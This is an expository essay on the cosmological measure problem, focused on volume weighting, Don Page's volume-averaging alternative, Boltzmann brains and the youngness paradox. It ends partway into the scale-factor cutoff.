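# Volume weighting in the measure problem of cosmology, and Don Page's objections to it

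## Why a very large universe needs a rule for counting observations

The measure problem in cosmology is how to get probabilities for observations from a theory in which the universe is so large that nearly every possible observation occurs somewhere. A measure is a rule that turns such a theory into probabilities that add up to one. The most obvious rule counts every occurrence of an observation equally, wherever and whenever it happens. Larger regions contain more occurrences and so get more weight, which is why cosmologists call this rule volume weighting. Don Page, a quantum cosmologist at the University of Alberta, once advocated volume weighting but has argued against it since 2008.

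### How inflation can go on forever

Most of the debate assumes that the early universe went through inflation, a period of roughly exponential expansion driven by a field called the inflaton. Inflation continues while the field's energy is high. As that energy falls, inflation stops, the leftover energy becomes hot matter, and the familiar history of the big bang begins.

In many models inflation stops in any given place but never stops everywhere. Guth, in *Eternal inflation and its implications*, explains why by following one region for one Hubble time, the time in which inflating space grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in every direction. The volume grows by e³, or about 20, so the region becomes 20 regions of the original size. In each of them the field that drives inflation has rolled a little way downhill, but it has also made a random quantum jump, up or down. Suppose there is a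 1 in 10 chance that the jump is upward and larger than the roll, so that the field ends higher than it began. Then on average the field is higher in two of the 20 regions, and after ten Hubble times there are about a thousand such regions. If the chance is only 1 in 40, the average number halves every Hubble time and falls to about a thousandth after ten. The number of inflating regions keeps growing, and inflation is eternal, if the chance is greater than 1 in 20. If the jumps follow a bell curve, this happens when their standard deviation exceeds about 0.61 of the distance the field rolls.

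Wherever the field does reach the bottom, a region like ours forms. Guth calls it a pocket universe, and eternal inflation makes infinitely many of them.

The definition of eternal inflation already involves volume. Tomberg and Dimopoulos (2025), in *Eternal inflation near inflection points*, let the fraction of space still inflating shrink as $e^{-\lambda N}$ while volume grows as $e^{3N}$, where N counts the factors of e by which lengths have grown. They call inflation eternal if λ is at most 3, because the inflating volume then never shrinks to nothing, however rare inflating patches become. They also point out that phrases like "a given time" have no meaning until one chooses a time coordinate.

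Guth thinks almost every inflationary model is eternal, though he grants that the argument is less rigorous for models in which the field rolls down a slope than for those in which it lingers on a plateau. *Breaking Eternal Inflation* (2025) objects on more basic grounds that the usual argument mistakes quantum uncertainty for random jumping, because the field has no definite value that could jump unless something acts as a measurement. It grants that if quantum states collapse spontaneously, the randomness is real and eternal inflation is possible again. Whether inflation is eternal affects whether we have to deal with infinite numbers, but it matters less for Page's main argument, which needs only a universe large enough to contain copies.

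### Why infinite numbers have no fixed ratio

If there are infinitely many pocket universes, there are infinitely many of every kind that can occur, and the question of what fraction has some property comes out as infinity divided by infinity. Guth's illustration uses the whole numbers. In the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4, and so on, 450 of the first 900 are odd, and the fraction settles at 1/2 as the list grows. Now write two odd numbers for every even one:

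1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …

This list also contains every whole number exactly once, yet 600 of its first 900 entries are odd, and the fraction of odd numbers approaches 2/3. The fraction changed only because we counted the same numbers in a different order.

Relativity prevents us from simply counting pocket universes in the order they form. No pocket universe lies in the future of another, so observers moving differently can disagree about which of two formed first. One can pick a time coordinate, count everything up to some cutoff and let the cutoff go to infinity, but the resulting fractions depend on the coordinate. One of the simplest choices leads to the youngness paradox, the prediction that we should find ourselves in a much younger universe. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) lists these problems among the open problems of inflation, and *A gentle introduction to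 the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen 2026) describes the measure problem as unsolved.

### What a measure has to deliver

Page (2008), in *Cosmological Measures without Volume Weighting*, states the goal precisely. Let $O_j$ be the possible observations and $T_i$ a theory. The theory should give a probability $P(O_j|T_i)$ for each observation, with

$$\sum_j P(O_j|T_i) = 1.$$

The list of possible observations must be fixed independently of the one we use to test the theory, and no item on it may be part of another. For example, the list cannot include both one person's data and the data of that person's whole civilisation. Page likes to treat the items as conscious perceptions, but the argument works equally well for data sets.

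A theory is testable because the probabilities it gives to all possible observations must sum to one. If it could give every observation a probability close to one, nothing we saw could count against it. Because the sum is fixed, any probability a theory gives to disordered observations leaves less for ordered ones like ours. Page (2014), in *Spacetime Average Density (SAD) Cosmological Measures*, treats the probability a theory gives to what we actually observe as the theory's likelihood, to be multiplied by its prior probability.

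### Why the quantum state is not enough

In a laboratory, quantum theory supplies these probabilities by itself. Each possible result has a projection operator, the mathematical form of a yes-or-no question such as "is the spin up?" Under Born's rule, the probability of a result is the average value of its operator in the quantum state. The results exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to one.

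In a large universe, different possible results of a measurement no longer exclude one another. Page (2022), in *Possibilities for probabilities*, imagines two identical copies of an observer, far apart, who each measure the spin of an electron. One finds it up and the other finds it down. "Up" and "down" each occur somewhere with probability 1, so their probabilities add up to 2. If each electron instead has an independent even chance, each result occurs somewhere with probability 3/4, for a total of 1.5, and with more copies the total rises towards 2. Dividing by the total would make the probabilities sum to 1 but would not make them useful, because in a big enough universe practically every possible observation is nearly certain to occur somewhere, so orderly and chaotic observations would come out about equally probable.

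Perhaps some cleverer yes-or-no question would do better than "does it occur somewhere?". Page (2010), in *Born's Rule Is Insufficient in a Large Universe*, gives a short proof that none does. Put the copies at places A and B, let the possible results be 1 and 2, and consider states of the form

$$|\psi\rangle = b_{12}|12\rangle + b_{21}|21\rangle,$$

where $|12\rangle$ means result 1 at A and result 2 at B. The probability of result 1 is $|b_{12}|^2$ at A and $|b_{21}|^2$ at B, and these two numbers add up to one. An observer who might be at either place should get an average of them, with some positive weight on each. Such an average can never equal 1, because that would require result 1 to be certain at both places.

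Born's rule, however, needs a fixed pair of operators, each of which picks out a single state, say $\psi_1$ for result 1 and $\psi_2$ for result 2. If the universe is in the state $\psi_1$, the rule gives result 1 a probability of exactly 1. So any fixed pair gives the wrong answer for some state. Choosing the operators after learning the state would avoid this problem, but it would also allow any probabilities one liked, and Page rules that out.

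*The Born Rule Dies* (Page 2009) points out that this difficulty is not peculiar to quantum theory. In a classical universe every event either happens or doesn't, and two different observations can both happen. Page borrows the physicist Max Tegmark's image of a bird, which sees the whole universe, and a frog, which sits at one place in it. Born's rule works for an observer with the bird's view, but we have only the frog's. Page suggests that the difficulty went unnoticed for so long because the part of the universe we can see is small compared with the number of ways of arranging matter. Even two snowflakes in it are unlikely to match molecule for molecule, so physicists could safely treat a laboratory as unique.

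Others accept the example but dispute the conclusion about Born's rule. In *Science in a Very Large Universe*, Srednicki and Hartle (2009) distinguish third-person probabilities, which concern what the universe contains, from first-person probabilities, which concern what we will see. Born's rule remains intact and gives the third-person probabilities. First-person probabilities also require assigning each copy a probability of being us, an assignment they call the xerographic distribution. They stress that no theory of the quantum state and its evolution can supply this distribution, because such a theory does not specify which copy we are.

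In *Rescuing the Born Rule for Quantum Cosmology*, Cooperman (2010) objects instead that Page defines the rule too narrowly. Quantum information theorists routinely use generalised measurements, whose operators need not be projections. For two copies, Cooperman's operator for result 1 gives full weight to the case where both copies get 1 and half weight to each case where only one does. Its average value equals the probability Page wants.

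Cooperman weights the two copies equally by giving each a probability of one half. That is a choice about how to count, and I see little left to dispute except whether to call it part of Born's rule. Those probabilities also don't settle how to count when the quantum state combines a universe containing two copies with one containing two thousand. This question arises even in a finite universe, where there are no infinite ratios, which is why Page regards the measure problem as more than a problem about infinity.

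### Volume weighting and Boltzmann brains

Volume weighting settles it in the simplest way. Divide spacetime into small regions, add up over all of them the probability that observation $O_j$ occurs there, and divide by the same sum for all observations together:

$$P(O_j|T_i) = \frac{\text{expected number of occurrences of } O_j}{\text{expected number of occurrences of all observations}}.$$

Under volume weighting, if a theory predicts three million occurrences of one observation, one million of another and no other observations, their probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. Where observers are spread evenly, the number of occurrences is proportional to volume. Page's alternative, volume averaging, uses the average number of occurrences per unit volume.

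The choice of rule can determine whether a model is ruled out. Tomberg and Dimopoulos studied models designed to produce primordial black holes, which would have formed from dense patches soon after inflation. In these models the inflaton field crosses a nearly flat stretch of its energy curve. In most of space the field gets across, and the result is a universe that fits our observations. In rare patches the field gets stuck and inflation continues forever, hidden inside what looks from outside like a black hole, and endless further universes form within. Many of those are so lumpy that they probably collapse before life can arise. Most of the rest are smooth only over short distances. Tomberg and Dimopoulos conclude that, under volume weighting, observers like us should see a very uneven cosmos, which we don't. They don't claim that this rules the models out, since one might reject volume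 weighting instead. But rejecting it would also weaken the argument that inflation needs no special starting conditions because it comes to dominate space once it begins anywhere.

Boltzmann brains pose a more general threat. These are short-lived observers that form by random thermal or vacuum fluctuations, perhaps complete with false memories, whereas ordinary observers owe their existence to stars, planets and evolution. Space whose expansion keeps accelerating, as ours appears to, retains a tiny temperature even after the stars burn out and the black holes evaporate, so such fluctuations never stop. Page mentions $e^{-10^{42}}$ as a possible rate for a one-kilogram brain, in any ordinary units. But any rate above zero, multiplied by an endless and growing volume, gives an infinite number of brains, while in any one comoving patch (a patch that expands with space) ordinary observers live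 only as long as stars can support them. Janssen puts the number of humans so far at about 120 billion.

If every occurrence counts equally, almost all observations belong to Boltzmann brains, and most of those observations would be jumbled. Observations as orderly as ours would have almost no probability. Page concludes that something in the calculation must be wrong, not that we are Boltzmann brains. He compares the result to the ultraviolet catastrophe, an absurd prediction of classical physics about heat radiation that Planck's quantum removed. His inference depends on typicality, the assumption that we may reason as if we were chosen at random from some class of observers. Srednicki and Hartle reject typicality as a general principle.

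### Where volume enters the calculation

A formula from Page's 2022 paper shows where one could intervene. With space and time written separately, the unnormalised weight of observation $O_j$ is

$$p_j = w_j \sum_k E_k \int dt \int dV \; W_k \, n_{jk}.$$

Here k labels the possible universes, $E_k$ is the weight the quantum state gives to each, and $n_{jk}$ is the density of occurrences of the observation. $W_k$ is a factor that may depend on place and time, and $w_j$ lets some kinds of observation count more than others (Page's example compares humans with the far more numerous ants). Plain volume weighting sets $W_k$ to 1 everywhere.

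Volume then enters in three places:

- **Within a spatial slice**, meaning all of space at one moment of the chosen time coordinate. The integral over dV adds up occurrences, so a slice ten times as large, with the same density of observers, gets ten times the weight. Dividing by the volume of the slice would remove that advantage without changing any ratio on the slice itself.
- **In the sum over time.** If space keeps growing, late slices outweigh early ones, and if it lasts forever the integral over dt has no finite value without a cutoff or a factor that shrinks with time.
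- **In the comparison of possible universes.** A universe that inflated more contributes a larger integral, which can offset a small $E_k$. Whether it does so depends on the model. *Logarithmic gravity from a very slow roll limit of inflation* (2026) finds the extra volume too weak to overcome its model's preference for small universes, and leaves open how to define the weighting at all once inflation is eternal.

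One can change any of these without changing the others. Page's 2008 proposal replaced the sum over each slice with an average, and he admitted he had no natural way to add up the slices.

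## Counting or averaging over space: Page's case against volume weighting

Under Page's 2008 rule, two spatial slices with the same density of observers count equally, even if one is a trillion times larger.

### The two formulas

Page compares the rules in a universe that is finite in both space and time. It begins in a big bang, expands, recollapses and ends at time T. Space at each moment is the three-dimensional counterpart of the surface of a ball, finite but without an edge. Its volume is $2\pi^2a^3(t)$, where $a(t)$, the scale factor, is its radius at time t. Let $n(t)$ be the number of times some observation occurs per unit volume per unit time, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same everywhere on a slice. Volume weighting gives the observation the weight

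$$N_{VW} = \int_0^T 2\pi^2 a^3(t)\, n(t)\, dt,$$

which is just the total number of times it occurs. Volume averaging gives it the weight

$$N_{VA} = \int_0^T n(t)\, dt.$$

The factor for the volume of space no longer appears. Under either rule, dividing an observation's weight by the sum of the weights of all observations gives its probability.

Suppose observation A occurs 1,000 times during one early year, and observation B occurs 8,000 times during one later year, when the radius of space has doubled and its volume is eight times as large. No other observations ever occur. Volume weighting gives B a probability of 8/9. Volume averaging gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each, because the density of observations is the same in both years.

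Averaging leaves the ratios on any one slice unchanged, so the rules differ only when we compare slices of different sizes, either at different times or in different possible universes. Page (2010), in *Agnesi Weighting for the Measure Problem of Cosmology*, renamed volume weighting "number averaging" and volume averaging "spatial density averaging". The new names make it clearer what each rule measures, but the old ones are still in common use.

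### How long until Boltzmann brains take over

Page's main objection to volume weighting is that it lets Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers. The probability that a brain forms in a given small region is $e^{-I}$, where $I$ is about $10^{42}$ for a one-kilogram brain that lasts only as long as light takes to cross it. Ordinary observers are also rare per unit volume, but far less rare than such brains.

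Under volume weighting, the brains catch up once space has grown by a factor of about $e^{10^{42}}$. In the far future the volume grows as $e^{3H_\Lambda t}$, where $H_\Lambda$ is the expansion rate that the cosmological constant (the constant energy density of empty space) will eventually produce. Since $1/H_\Lambda$ is about 16 billion years, the volume grows by a factor of $e$ about every 5 billion years. The required growth therefore takes about $10^{42}$ of these periods, or roughly $10^{52}$ years.

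Under volume averaging the growth of space no longer helps the brains. Their density per year settles at a constant value near $e^{-10^{42}}$, and they can overtake ordinary observers only by accumulating years. That takes about $e^{10^{42}}$ years, a number with some $4 \times 10^{41}$ digits. The figures change if a brain must last longer before it can observe anything, though Page thinks the briefest kind would do:

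| One-kilogram brain lasting | I | Brains dominate under volume weighting after | Brains dominate under volume averaging after |
|---|---|---|---|
| as long as light takes to cross it | $10^{42}$ | $10^{52}$ years | $e^{10^{42}}$ years |
| 0.1 second | $10^{50}$ | $10^{60}$ years | $e^{10^{50}}$ years |
| tens of billions of years | $10^{69}$ | $10^{79}$ years | $e^{10^{69}}$ years |

Averaging over space only postpones the problem, because if the universe lasts forever and every year counts equally, Boltzmann brains still dominate eventually. Page therefore needs either a universe that ends or a rule that gives late times less weight, such as the Agnesi weighting he added in 2010. He considers an end within $e^{10^{42}}$ years plausible. For comparison, a space like ours would return close to an earlier state after the recurrence time, about $e^{10^{123}}$ years. Page points out that the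 logarithms of the logarithms of the two times (about 97 and 283) are of the same order of magnitude, though this is a loose standard of closeness.

### Why random decay must be so fast

The limit of $10^{52}$ years assumes that the universe ends everywhere on a fixed date, and Page knows of nothing likely to make it do so. It would more naturally end at random, when a small bubble of a different vacuum forms somewhere, expands at nearly the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Page (2006), in *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?*, showed that in that case counting by number requires a far shorter lifetime.

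The arithmetic is the same as in Guth's account of eternal inflation, with surviving space in place of inflating space. The volume of space will eventually grow about 20-fold every 16 billion years. If a given place has at least a 1 in 20 chance of surviving that long, the expected volume of surviving space never shrinks, and the expected number of Boltzmann brains becomes infinite.

More exactly, let A be the rate at which bubbles form per unit volume per unit time. A place survives if no bubble has formed anywhere in the part of its past from which light could reach it. If that part has a spacetime volume $V_4$, the chance of survival is $e^{-AV_4}$. At late times $V_4$ grows by $4\pi/(3H_\Lambda^3)$ per unit time, in units where the speed of light is 1, while the volume of space grows as $e^{3H_\Lambda t}$. Survival therefore falls faster than space grows only if

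$$A > \frac{9}{4\pi}H_\Lambda^4.$$

With the measurements available in 2006, this means that our universe's chance of surviving falls to one half within at most 19 billion years. Page calculated that it had at least a 4% chance of ending before now. For a population of nearly 7 billion, the present risk amounts to an expected seven deaths per century, although everyone would die at once if the universe ended.

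No observation rules this out, but the decay rate would have to fall in a narrow window. If it were more than about a thousand times the minimum, it would be surprising to find ourselves living so late. In one string-theory model, this window fixes the mass of the gravitino, a hypothetical particle, to within about 0.6%. The need for observers could explain why the rate is not higher, since faster decay would leave few of them. But a longer-lasting universe would have plenty of observers, nearly all of them Boltzmann brains, so this need cannot explain why the rate is not lower. *Possible Anthropic Support for a Decaying Universe* (2009) still treats this fine-tuning as unexplained.

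The argument also assumes that we should count everything that ever happens in a fixed comoving patch. In a second paper that year, *Is Our Universe Decaying at an Astronomical Rate?*, Page (2006) called this assumption untested when space is infinite. He granted that rival ways of counting fit our observations better unless the universe is decaying this fast.

The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin offered one of those rivals in *Freak observers and the measure of the multiverse*. He still counts observers but splits the count into two factors: how often each kind of random vacuum fluctuation happens, and how many observers develop from it. A lone Boltzmann brain is a fluctuation that yields one observer, while a bubble that grows into a pocket universe like ours yields infinitely many, so the brain's relative weight is zero. Page accepted this as a possible way to handle the infinities but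 found it unnatural. It works only because the number of ordinary observers is infinite too, which brings back the ambiguity of infinite ratios.

Others change the physics rather than the weighting. In *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe*, Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani (2026) choose the energy levels of a finite quantum system so that its history repeats exactly, after a time much shorter than the usual recurrence time. Each cycle begins in a highly ordered state and leaves relatively little time for random fluctuations, so typical observers appear in the aftermath of a big bang. Carroll and his colleagues have not yet shown how such a system would give rise to space.

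Averaging appears to remove the need for rapid decay, because the result now depends on the universe's expected lifetime, not its expected volume. That lifetime may be as long as $e^{10^{42}}$ years. But the physicist Raphael Bousso pointed out to Page that if bubbles form slowly, the space between them keeps expanding and they never fill it. The slices then continue forever through the remaining space, the average density of brains on them barely falls, and the sum over time is infinite again. Page thought this was probably right. Slow decay therefore helps only if it can end the universe as a whole. To allow for this, Page could only postulate that the quantum weight of a whole slice shrinks as bubbles form. This made him uneasy, because an event in one place would affect all of space at once.

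### The reward for inflating longer

Volume weighting can also give an infinite total long before any Boltzmann brains appear. The quantum state of the universe includes possibilities with different amounts of inflation, and each additional factor of e in length multiplies the volume by about 20. If each such step makes a possibility less than 20 times rarer, larger universes always contribute more, and the total is infinite. Under averaging, each possible universe contributes its quantum probability multiplied by its density of observations. If that density has an upper limit, the total over all possibilities at one moment is finite.

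Volume weighting also distorts predictions about the constants of nature. One example is Q, the size of the density variations in the early universe from which galaxies grew. The observed value is about $10^{-5}$, and cosmologists estimate that life could arise for values between roughly $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$. In *Density Perturbations and the Cosmological Constant from Inflationary Landscapes*, Feldstein, Hall and Watari asked what value a typical observer would see if the parameters of inflation varied from region to region.

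In their simplest model, the inflaton's energy is proportional to the square of the field, with a coefficient that varies between regions. A smaller coefficient gives a smaller Q. It also lets the field start higher before quantum jumps take over, which makes inflation longer, with the largest number of factors of e roughly equal to $1/Q$. The volume depends exponentially on that number, so

$$P(Q) \propto e^{1/Q},$$

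apart from numerical factors and the effect of Q on how many observers form. Almost everyone should then see a value near or below the bottom of the range. Only about $e^{-10^6}$ of the observers within the range would see a Q of $10^{-5}$ or more. A model with a more realistic energy curve had the same problem.

Garriga and Vilenkin, in *Anthropic prediction for Lambda and the Q catastrophe*, independently reached a similar result. They kept volume weighting and concluded that the density variations must come from a second field, whose fluctuations are independent of how long inflation lasts. Feldstein and colleagues also looked for models in which Q does not vary with the length of inflation. Page instead blames the weighting, and says that averaging appears to avoid the catastrophe.

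Whether averaging avoids the catastrophe depends on where the different values of Q occur. If each value belongs to a separate possible universe, averaging divides each universe's count by its own volume, and the advantage of long inflation disappears. If the values occur in different regions of one slice, averaging leaves the ratios between their counts unchanged, and the catastrophe remains. Feldstein and colleagues describe patches of a single universe, so Page's remedy does not solve the problem in the case they studied.

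Even with separate universes, a milder problem could return. Garriga and Vilenkin discuss an argument that, if all strengths of the inflaton's self-interaction were equally likely beforehand, a Q of $10^{-4}$ would be about $10^5$ times more probable than the observed value. They avoid this result because volume growth favors smaller values of Q by a much larger factor. Page cannot appeal to volume growth, but he could deny that all strengths are equally likely.

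Page's rule also removes an argument that space is infinite. Under volume weighting, possibilities with unlimited inflation dominate, which gives a nonzero probability that space had become infinite by the time observers appeared. Under averaging, most of the probability belongs to universes that inflated by a limited amount. If space closes on itself, it may then be certain that its volume is bounded. Page thinks little is lost, since no observation supports an infinite volume and it is hard to imagine one that could.

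*Parallel Universes* gives a separate reason to doubt that infinite space deserves more weight. In some finite universes, anyone who travels far enough in a straight line returns to the starting point. The inhabitants of such a universe could not distinguish it from an infinite one in which the same pattern repeats forever. Volume weighting gives the finite universe zero weight relative to the infinite one, although the two are mathematically equivalent.

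### Vilenkin's objection from relative numbers

Vilenkin objected to Page privately that averaging gives the wrong answer for a finite universe, the one case where the right answer seems obvious. There, the probability of a result should be the fraction of cases in which it occurs. Vilenkin (2013) also argues in *Global structure of the multiverse and the measure problem* that if spacetime were finite, we could find relative probabilities simply by counting. In the example with observations A and B, if all 9,000 observers bet that they were seeing B, 8,000 of them would win, but volume averaging gives A and B equal probability.

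Page admits that his rule violates this principle but sees no evidence against the rule. In the 200,000 years that modern humans have existed, the volume of space has grown by less than 0.005%. Averaging therefore gives each of our observations at most about 0.005% less weight than one made by an early human, a difference we have no way of noticing.

This reply shows only that averaging is harmless over human history, not that it is right. Over billions of years the effect is large. Five billion years ago space had roughly a third of its present volume, so each observation made then would count about three times as much as one made now. We know of no observers from that time to compare ourselves with.

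The principle of relative numbers also doesn't always determine probabilities in quantum theory. Page notes that a quantum state can combine two finite universes with different numbers of observations, which leaves two reasonable ways to count. Suppose the universes are equally probable, and one contains three sightings of a loon and one of a bear, while the other contains ten of a loon and 90 of a bear. Averaging the fractions gives loons a probability of 42.5%, while adding up the expected numbers first gives 12.5%. Vilenkin's principle determines the probabilities within each universe, but not how to combine them. It still counts against volume averaging within a single universe, where Page's only reply is that nobody could notice.

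That reply assumes that most of the slice through us lies in a universe expanding as slowly as ours. If our universe began as a bubble inside a much faster-expanding parent, most of the slice would lie in the parent. The slice's volume would grow enormously even over short times, so the weight of our observations would fall just as fast, and averaging would itself produce the youngness paradox. Page prefers to assume that our universe formed more directly. He doubts that the arrow of time, the steady increase of disorder from an orderly beginning, would survive a long chain of bubbles within bubbles.

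### Which slices, and how to add them

Page calls his rule somewhat ad hoc, because no underlying quantum theory implies it. He defends it as the simplest alternative to volume weighting on a single slice. He is much less happy with the choice of slices, which he calls "an ugly part" of the proposal.

Page's first choice is slices on which space expands at the same average rate everywhere. The local geometry determines each slice, but the physicist I-Sheng Yang found that such slices cover only a small part of a bubble that forms inside an inflating region. If our universe is such a bubble, they might never reach us. Page's second option is to start from one slice and group all later points by the length of their longest possible history since then. The resulting slices have kinks where two longest histories meet, and someone must choose the initial slice. A third option keeps the average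 energy density fixed and makes the flow of energy across each slice as small as possible. Nobody had yet checked whether these slices cover spacetime without crossing.

One must also decide how much each slice counts. The formula for $N_{VA}$ weights slices by the time between them. Weighting them by the change in the expansion rate would keep Boltzmann brains from dominating even in an eternal universe, because that rate approaches a constant and late slices add almost nothing. But Page and Stephen Hawking had earlier given an argument that favours ordinary time. A third option, weighting each slice by its volume, restores volume weighting. Page rejects this third option because of its consequences, though he says it isn't obvious in advance that any of the three is far better than the others.

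### Both rules in later work

Some cosmologists have adopted averaging. In *Cosmological measure with volume averaging and the vacuum energy problem*, Astashenok and Del Popolo (2012) used star formation to estimate how many observers would see each value of the cosmological constant. Counting observers within the cosmological horizon, they found that the number grows without limit as the constant approaches zero, and they concluded that an observer should measure exactly zero with probability 1. This conclusion is too strong, because near zero the number grows only as one over the square root of the constant, and the area under such a curve is finite there. The probability of measuring exactly zero would be 1 only if the theory gave that exact value some probability to begin with.

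Astashenok and Del Popolo then divide by the volume of spacetime, whereas Page averages differently. The most likely value of the cosmological constant becomes five to ten times the observed one, which they consider close enough. But averaging also favours universes with a negative constant, because these collapse early and so their observers are spread over less spacetime. Astashenok and Del Popolo reply that we already know the constant is positive and should compare ourselves only with other observers who know this too. They also suggest that universes like ours might decay within about 20 billion years, although averaging was supposed to make such rapid decay unnecessary.

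Volume weighting is still used. In July 2025, Tomberg and Dimopoulos used it to argue that inflation models built to produce primordial black holes conflict with the smooth cosmos we see. They found eternal inflation in all three of the published models they tested. They did not calculate the probabilities in detail, but they think the comparison is clear. They argue that a large enough finite patch of the smooth, ordinary universe contains infinitely many uneven universes hidden inside its black holes, and that none of these contains an ordinary universe. Some of the hidden universes are smooth over distances as large as we can see, but they are greatly outnumbered because they require a rarer quantum jump.

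One could argue that the hidden universes don't affect what we should expect to see. Tomberg and Dimopoulos reply that anyone who dismisses these universes despite their volume cannot then use volume to explain how inflation began, by saying that even a rare inflating patch soon fills most of space.

Page's rule does not fully support either side of this argument. If a slice runs through both the ordinary universe and the hidden ones, averaging leaves their ratio unchanged, so it does not help the black-hole models. For the same reason, it still favours an inflating patch over the rest of the space in which it started. The explanation based on size fails only when one compares separate possible universes, because averaging gives an inflating universe no advantage for being larger. In that comparison, the quantum state itself has to favour universes that start small and dense and then inflate.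 In 2008 Page was still looking for such a state.

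## Adding up over time: the youngness paradox and the choice of cutoff

A measure must also assign a weight to each moment, because in an eternally inflating universe the total over all time is infinite. If we count only up to a cutoff, the total is finite, but the probabilities depend on which time coordinate defines the cutoff.

### Counting up to a fixed proper time

The simplest cutoff uses proper time, the time an ordinary clock shows. We can imagine a small patch of inflating space filled with clocks, all set to zero and left to drift as space expands. Volume weighting with a proper-time cutoff counts every observation made before the local clock reads t.

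Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, show what goes wrong. Let H be the expansion rate of the fastest-expanding kind of space, which soon drives the growth of everything else. The total volume grows as $e^{3Ht}$, and new pocket universes form in proportion to it, so the number of pockets like ours that have formed by time t is

$$n(t) = C\,e^{3Ht},$$

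where C is a constant. An observation made when a pocket has age τ counts only if the pocket formed before $t-\tau$. If $f(\tau)$ is the rate at which one pocket produces observations at that age, the number counted is proportional to $f(\tau)\,n(t-\tau)$. The probability of living at age τ is therefore

$$P(\tau) \propto f(\tau)\, e^{-3H\tau}.$$

The cutoff time t has dropped out, so moving it to infinity changes nothing.

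The fastest inflation may double the size of space in little more than the Planck time, about $10^{-43}$ seconds. In that case, for every pocket that reaches an age of 13.7 billion years before the cutoff, about $\exp(10^{60})$ reach 13 billion. The younger pockets may hold fewer observers each, but $f(\tau)$ could not make up for such a large factor. This is the youngness paradox. Even observers one minute younger than us should vastly outnumber us, and the most common observers would be "Boltzmann babies", random fluctuations in the hot, dense universe just after a pocket forms.

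This first calculation treats a pocket as a block of fixed size, although a real pocket's wall expands at nearly the speed of light and its interior is infinite. Bousso and colleagues repeat the calculation with the correct geometry. The cutoff then includes only a finite part of each pocket's interior, and the result depends on age exactly as before.

Although nobody observes the age of the universe directly, we do observe the background radiation left over from the big bang, which cools as the universe ages and is now at 2.7 K. If no observers existed before the universe was 10 billion years old, almost all observers would live very close to that age and measure about 3.3 K, with variations of roughly one part in 100,000 from place to place. The formula Bousso and colleagues use gives a chance of about $e^{-3\times10^8}$ of finding a patch as cold as 2.7 K at that age, which is still enormously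 larger than the chance of living 3.7 billion years later. If observers could exist earlier, the predicted temperature would be even higher.

Guth argues that, under this cutoff, we should be the most advanced civilisation in the visible universe. He assumes somewhat slower inflation, in which the number of pockets still grows by a factor of $\exp(10^{37})$ every second. If a civilisation as advanced as ours needs some minimum time to develop, our pocket must be at least that old. For another civilisation in it to be one second ahead of us, the pocket must be at least one second older, and such pockets are rarer by the same factor. Guth notes that the absence of more advanced civilisations would explain why searches for alien signals have found nothing, but he thinks it more likely that the cutoff is wrong.

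### How the same growth removes Boltzmann brains

The growth that makes old pockets rare also makes Boltzmann brains rare. The Stanford physicist Andrei Linde, in *Sinks in the Landscape, Boltzmann Brains, and the Cosmological Constant Problem*, considers two vacua, meaning two possible states of empty space with different energies. Ours expands slowly, at a rate $H_1$, and the other expands much faster, at a rate $H_2$. Bits of the fast vacuum keep turning into ours. Each region of our vacuum lasts long enough to produce far more Boltzmann brains than ordinary observers. Yet at any given proper time, nearly all the space in our vacuum has only recently emerged from the fast one, so ordinary observers dominate. Linde finds

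$$\frac{\text{Boltzmann brains}}{\text{ordinary observers}} \approx \frac{\Gamma_B}{3(H_2-H_1)},$$

where $\Gamma_B$ is the rate at which brains form. He takes this rate to be about $10^{-10^{50}}$ in Planck units. The denominator hardly matters, since even our own very slow expansion rate is about $10^{-60}$ in the same units.

This result neither requires our universe to decay within 20 billion years nor depends on how inflation began. Linde also defends proper time as the natural clock to use, because it measures the pace of chemical reactions and biological evolution.

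### Counting at one moment or over whole lives

In *Return of the Boltzmann Brains*, Page (2006) replied with an analogy in which people have 100 youthful years of frequent, mostly orderly observations, followed by trillions of senile years of rare, mostly disordered ones. Each person makes more disordered observations than orderly ones over a lifetime. But if the population grows fast enough, most observations at any one moment are orderly, because most people are young.

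Suppose a person makes a million observations a year during a youth of 100 years, then one a year during a senility of a trillion years. Each life contains 100 million youthful observations and a trillion senile ones, so the senile ones outnumber the youthful ones by 10,000 to 1. Now suppose the number of births has been growing by 2% a year for a very long time. About 86% of the people alive at any moment are then under 100, and in any one year youthful observations outnumber senile ones by more than six million to one.

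The two counts disagree only because the growth never stops. If births stayed level, a count at one moment would also favour the senile observations by 10,000 to 1, and so would the total if growth stopped and everyone lived out their lives. With endless growth, there are infinitely many observations of each kind, and the ratio depends on the order in which one counts them, as with Guth's odd and even numbers.

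Page thought it more natural to count whole lives. In cosmology this means taking one connected region of our vacuum and counting everything that happens in it, however late. Page conceded that Boltzmann brains then dominate unless the region decays quickly. He argued that Linde's rule is not the only natural one, but admitted that he had no good solution of his own.

Linde, apparently with this rule in mind, objected that Page's measure ignores all observers born after new bubbles form, a restriction he found very hard to justify. He also offered the analogy of a growing population, in which the average age of the living is well below half the life expectancy. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Linde acknowledged that this does not settle which kind of count to use when we ask what we should expect to observe.

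Linde answered the youngness paradox by counting regions of each kind as they form, instead of comparing how much space of each kind exists at a given time. Bousso and colleagues object that this leaves the measure incomplete, because it gives no probabilities for the temperature an observer will find. It also favours pockets with a short period of inflation, since these form sooner, and so predicts strongly curved space.

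Linde later suggested a correction factor to compensate for the time an observation takes to arise. Bousso and colleagues tried several ways to define it. One bases the correction for each temperature on the average time the universe takes to cool to it. But unusually cold patches in young pockets then get the full correction despite arising early, and the most probable temperature becomes the lowest possible one. Another counts every observation in a pocket as soon as the pocket forms. This removes the bias toward young pockets, but it amounts to Page's count over each pocket's whole life, which brings back an infinite number of Boltzmann brains.

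A successful cutoff must therefore reduce the weight of late times enough to suppress Boltzmann brains, but not so much that observing a universe 13.7 billion years old becomes extremely improbable.

### Measuring time by expansion

The scale-factor cutoff does this by using the expansion of space as the clock. De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse*, describe it with an imaginary dust spread evenly through the starting patch. As space expands the dust thins out, and counting stops wherever its density falls below a fixed level. If a is the factor by which lengths have grown, the time coordinate is

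$$t = \ln a.$$

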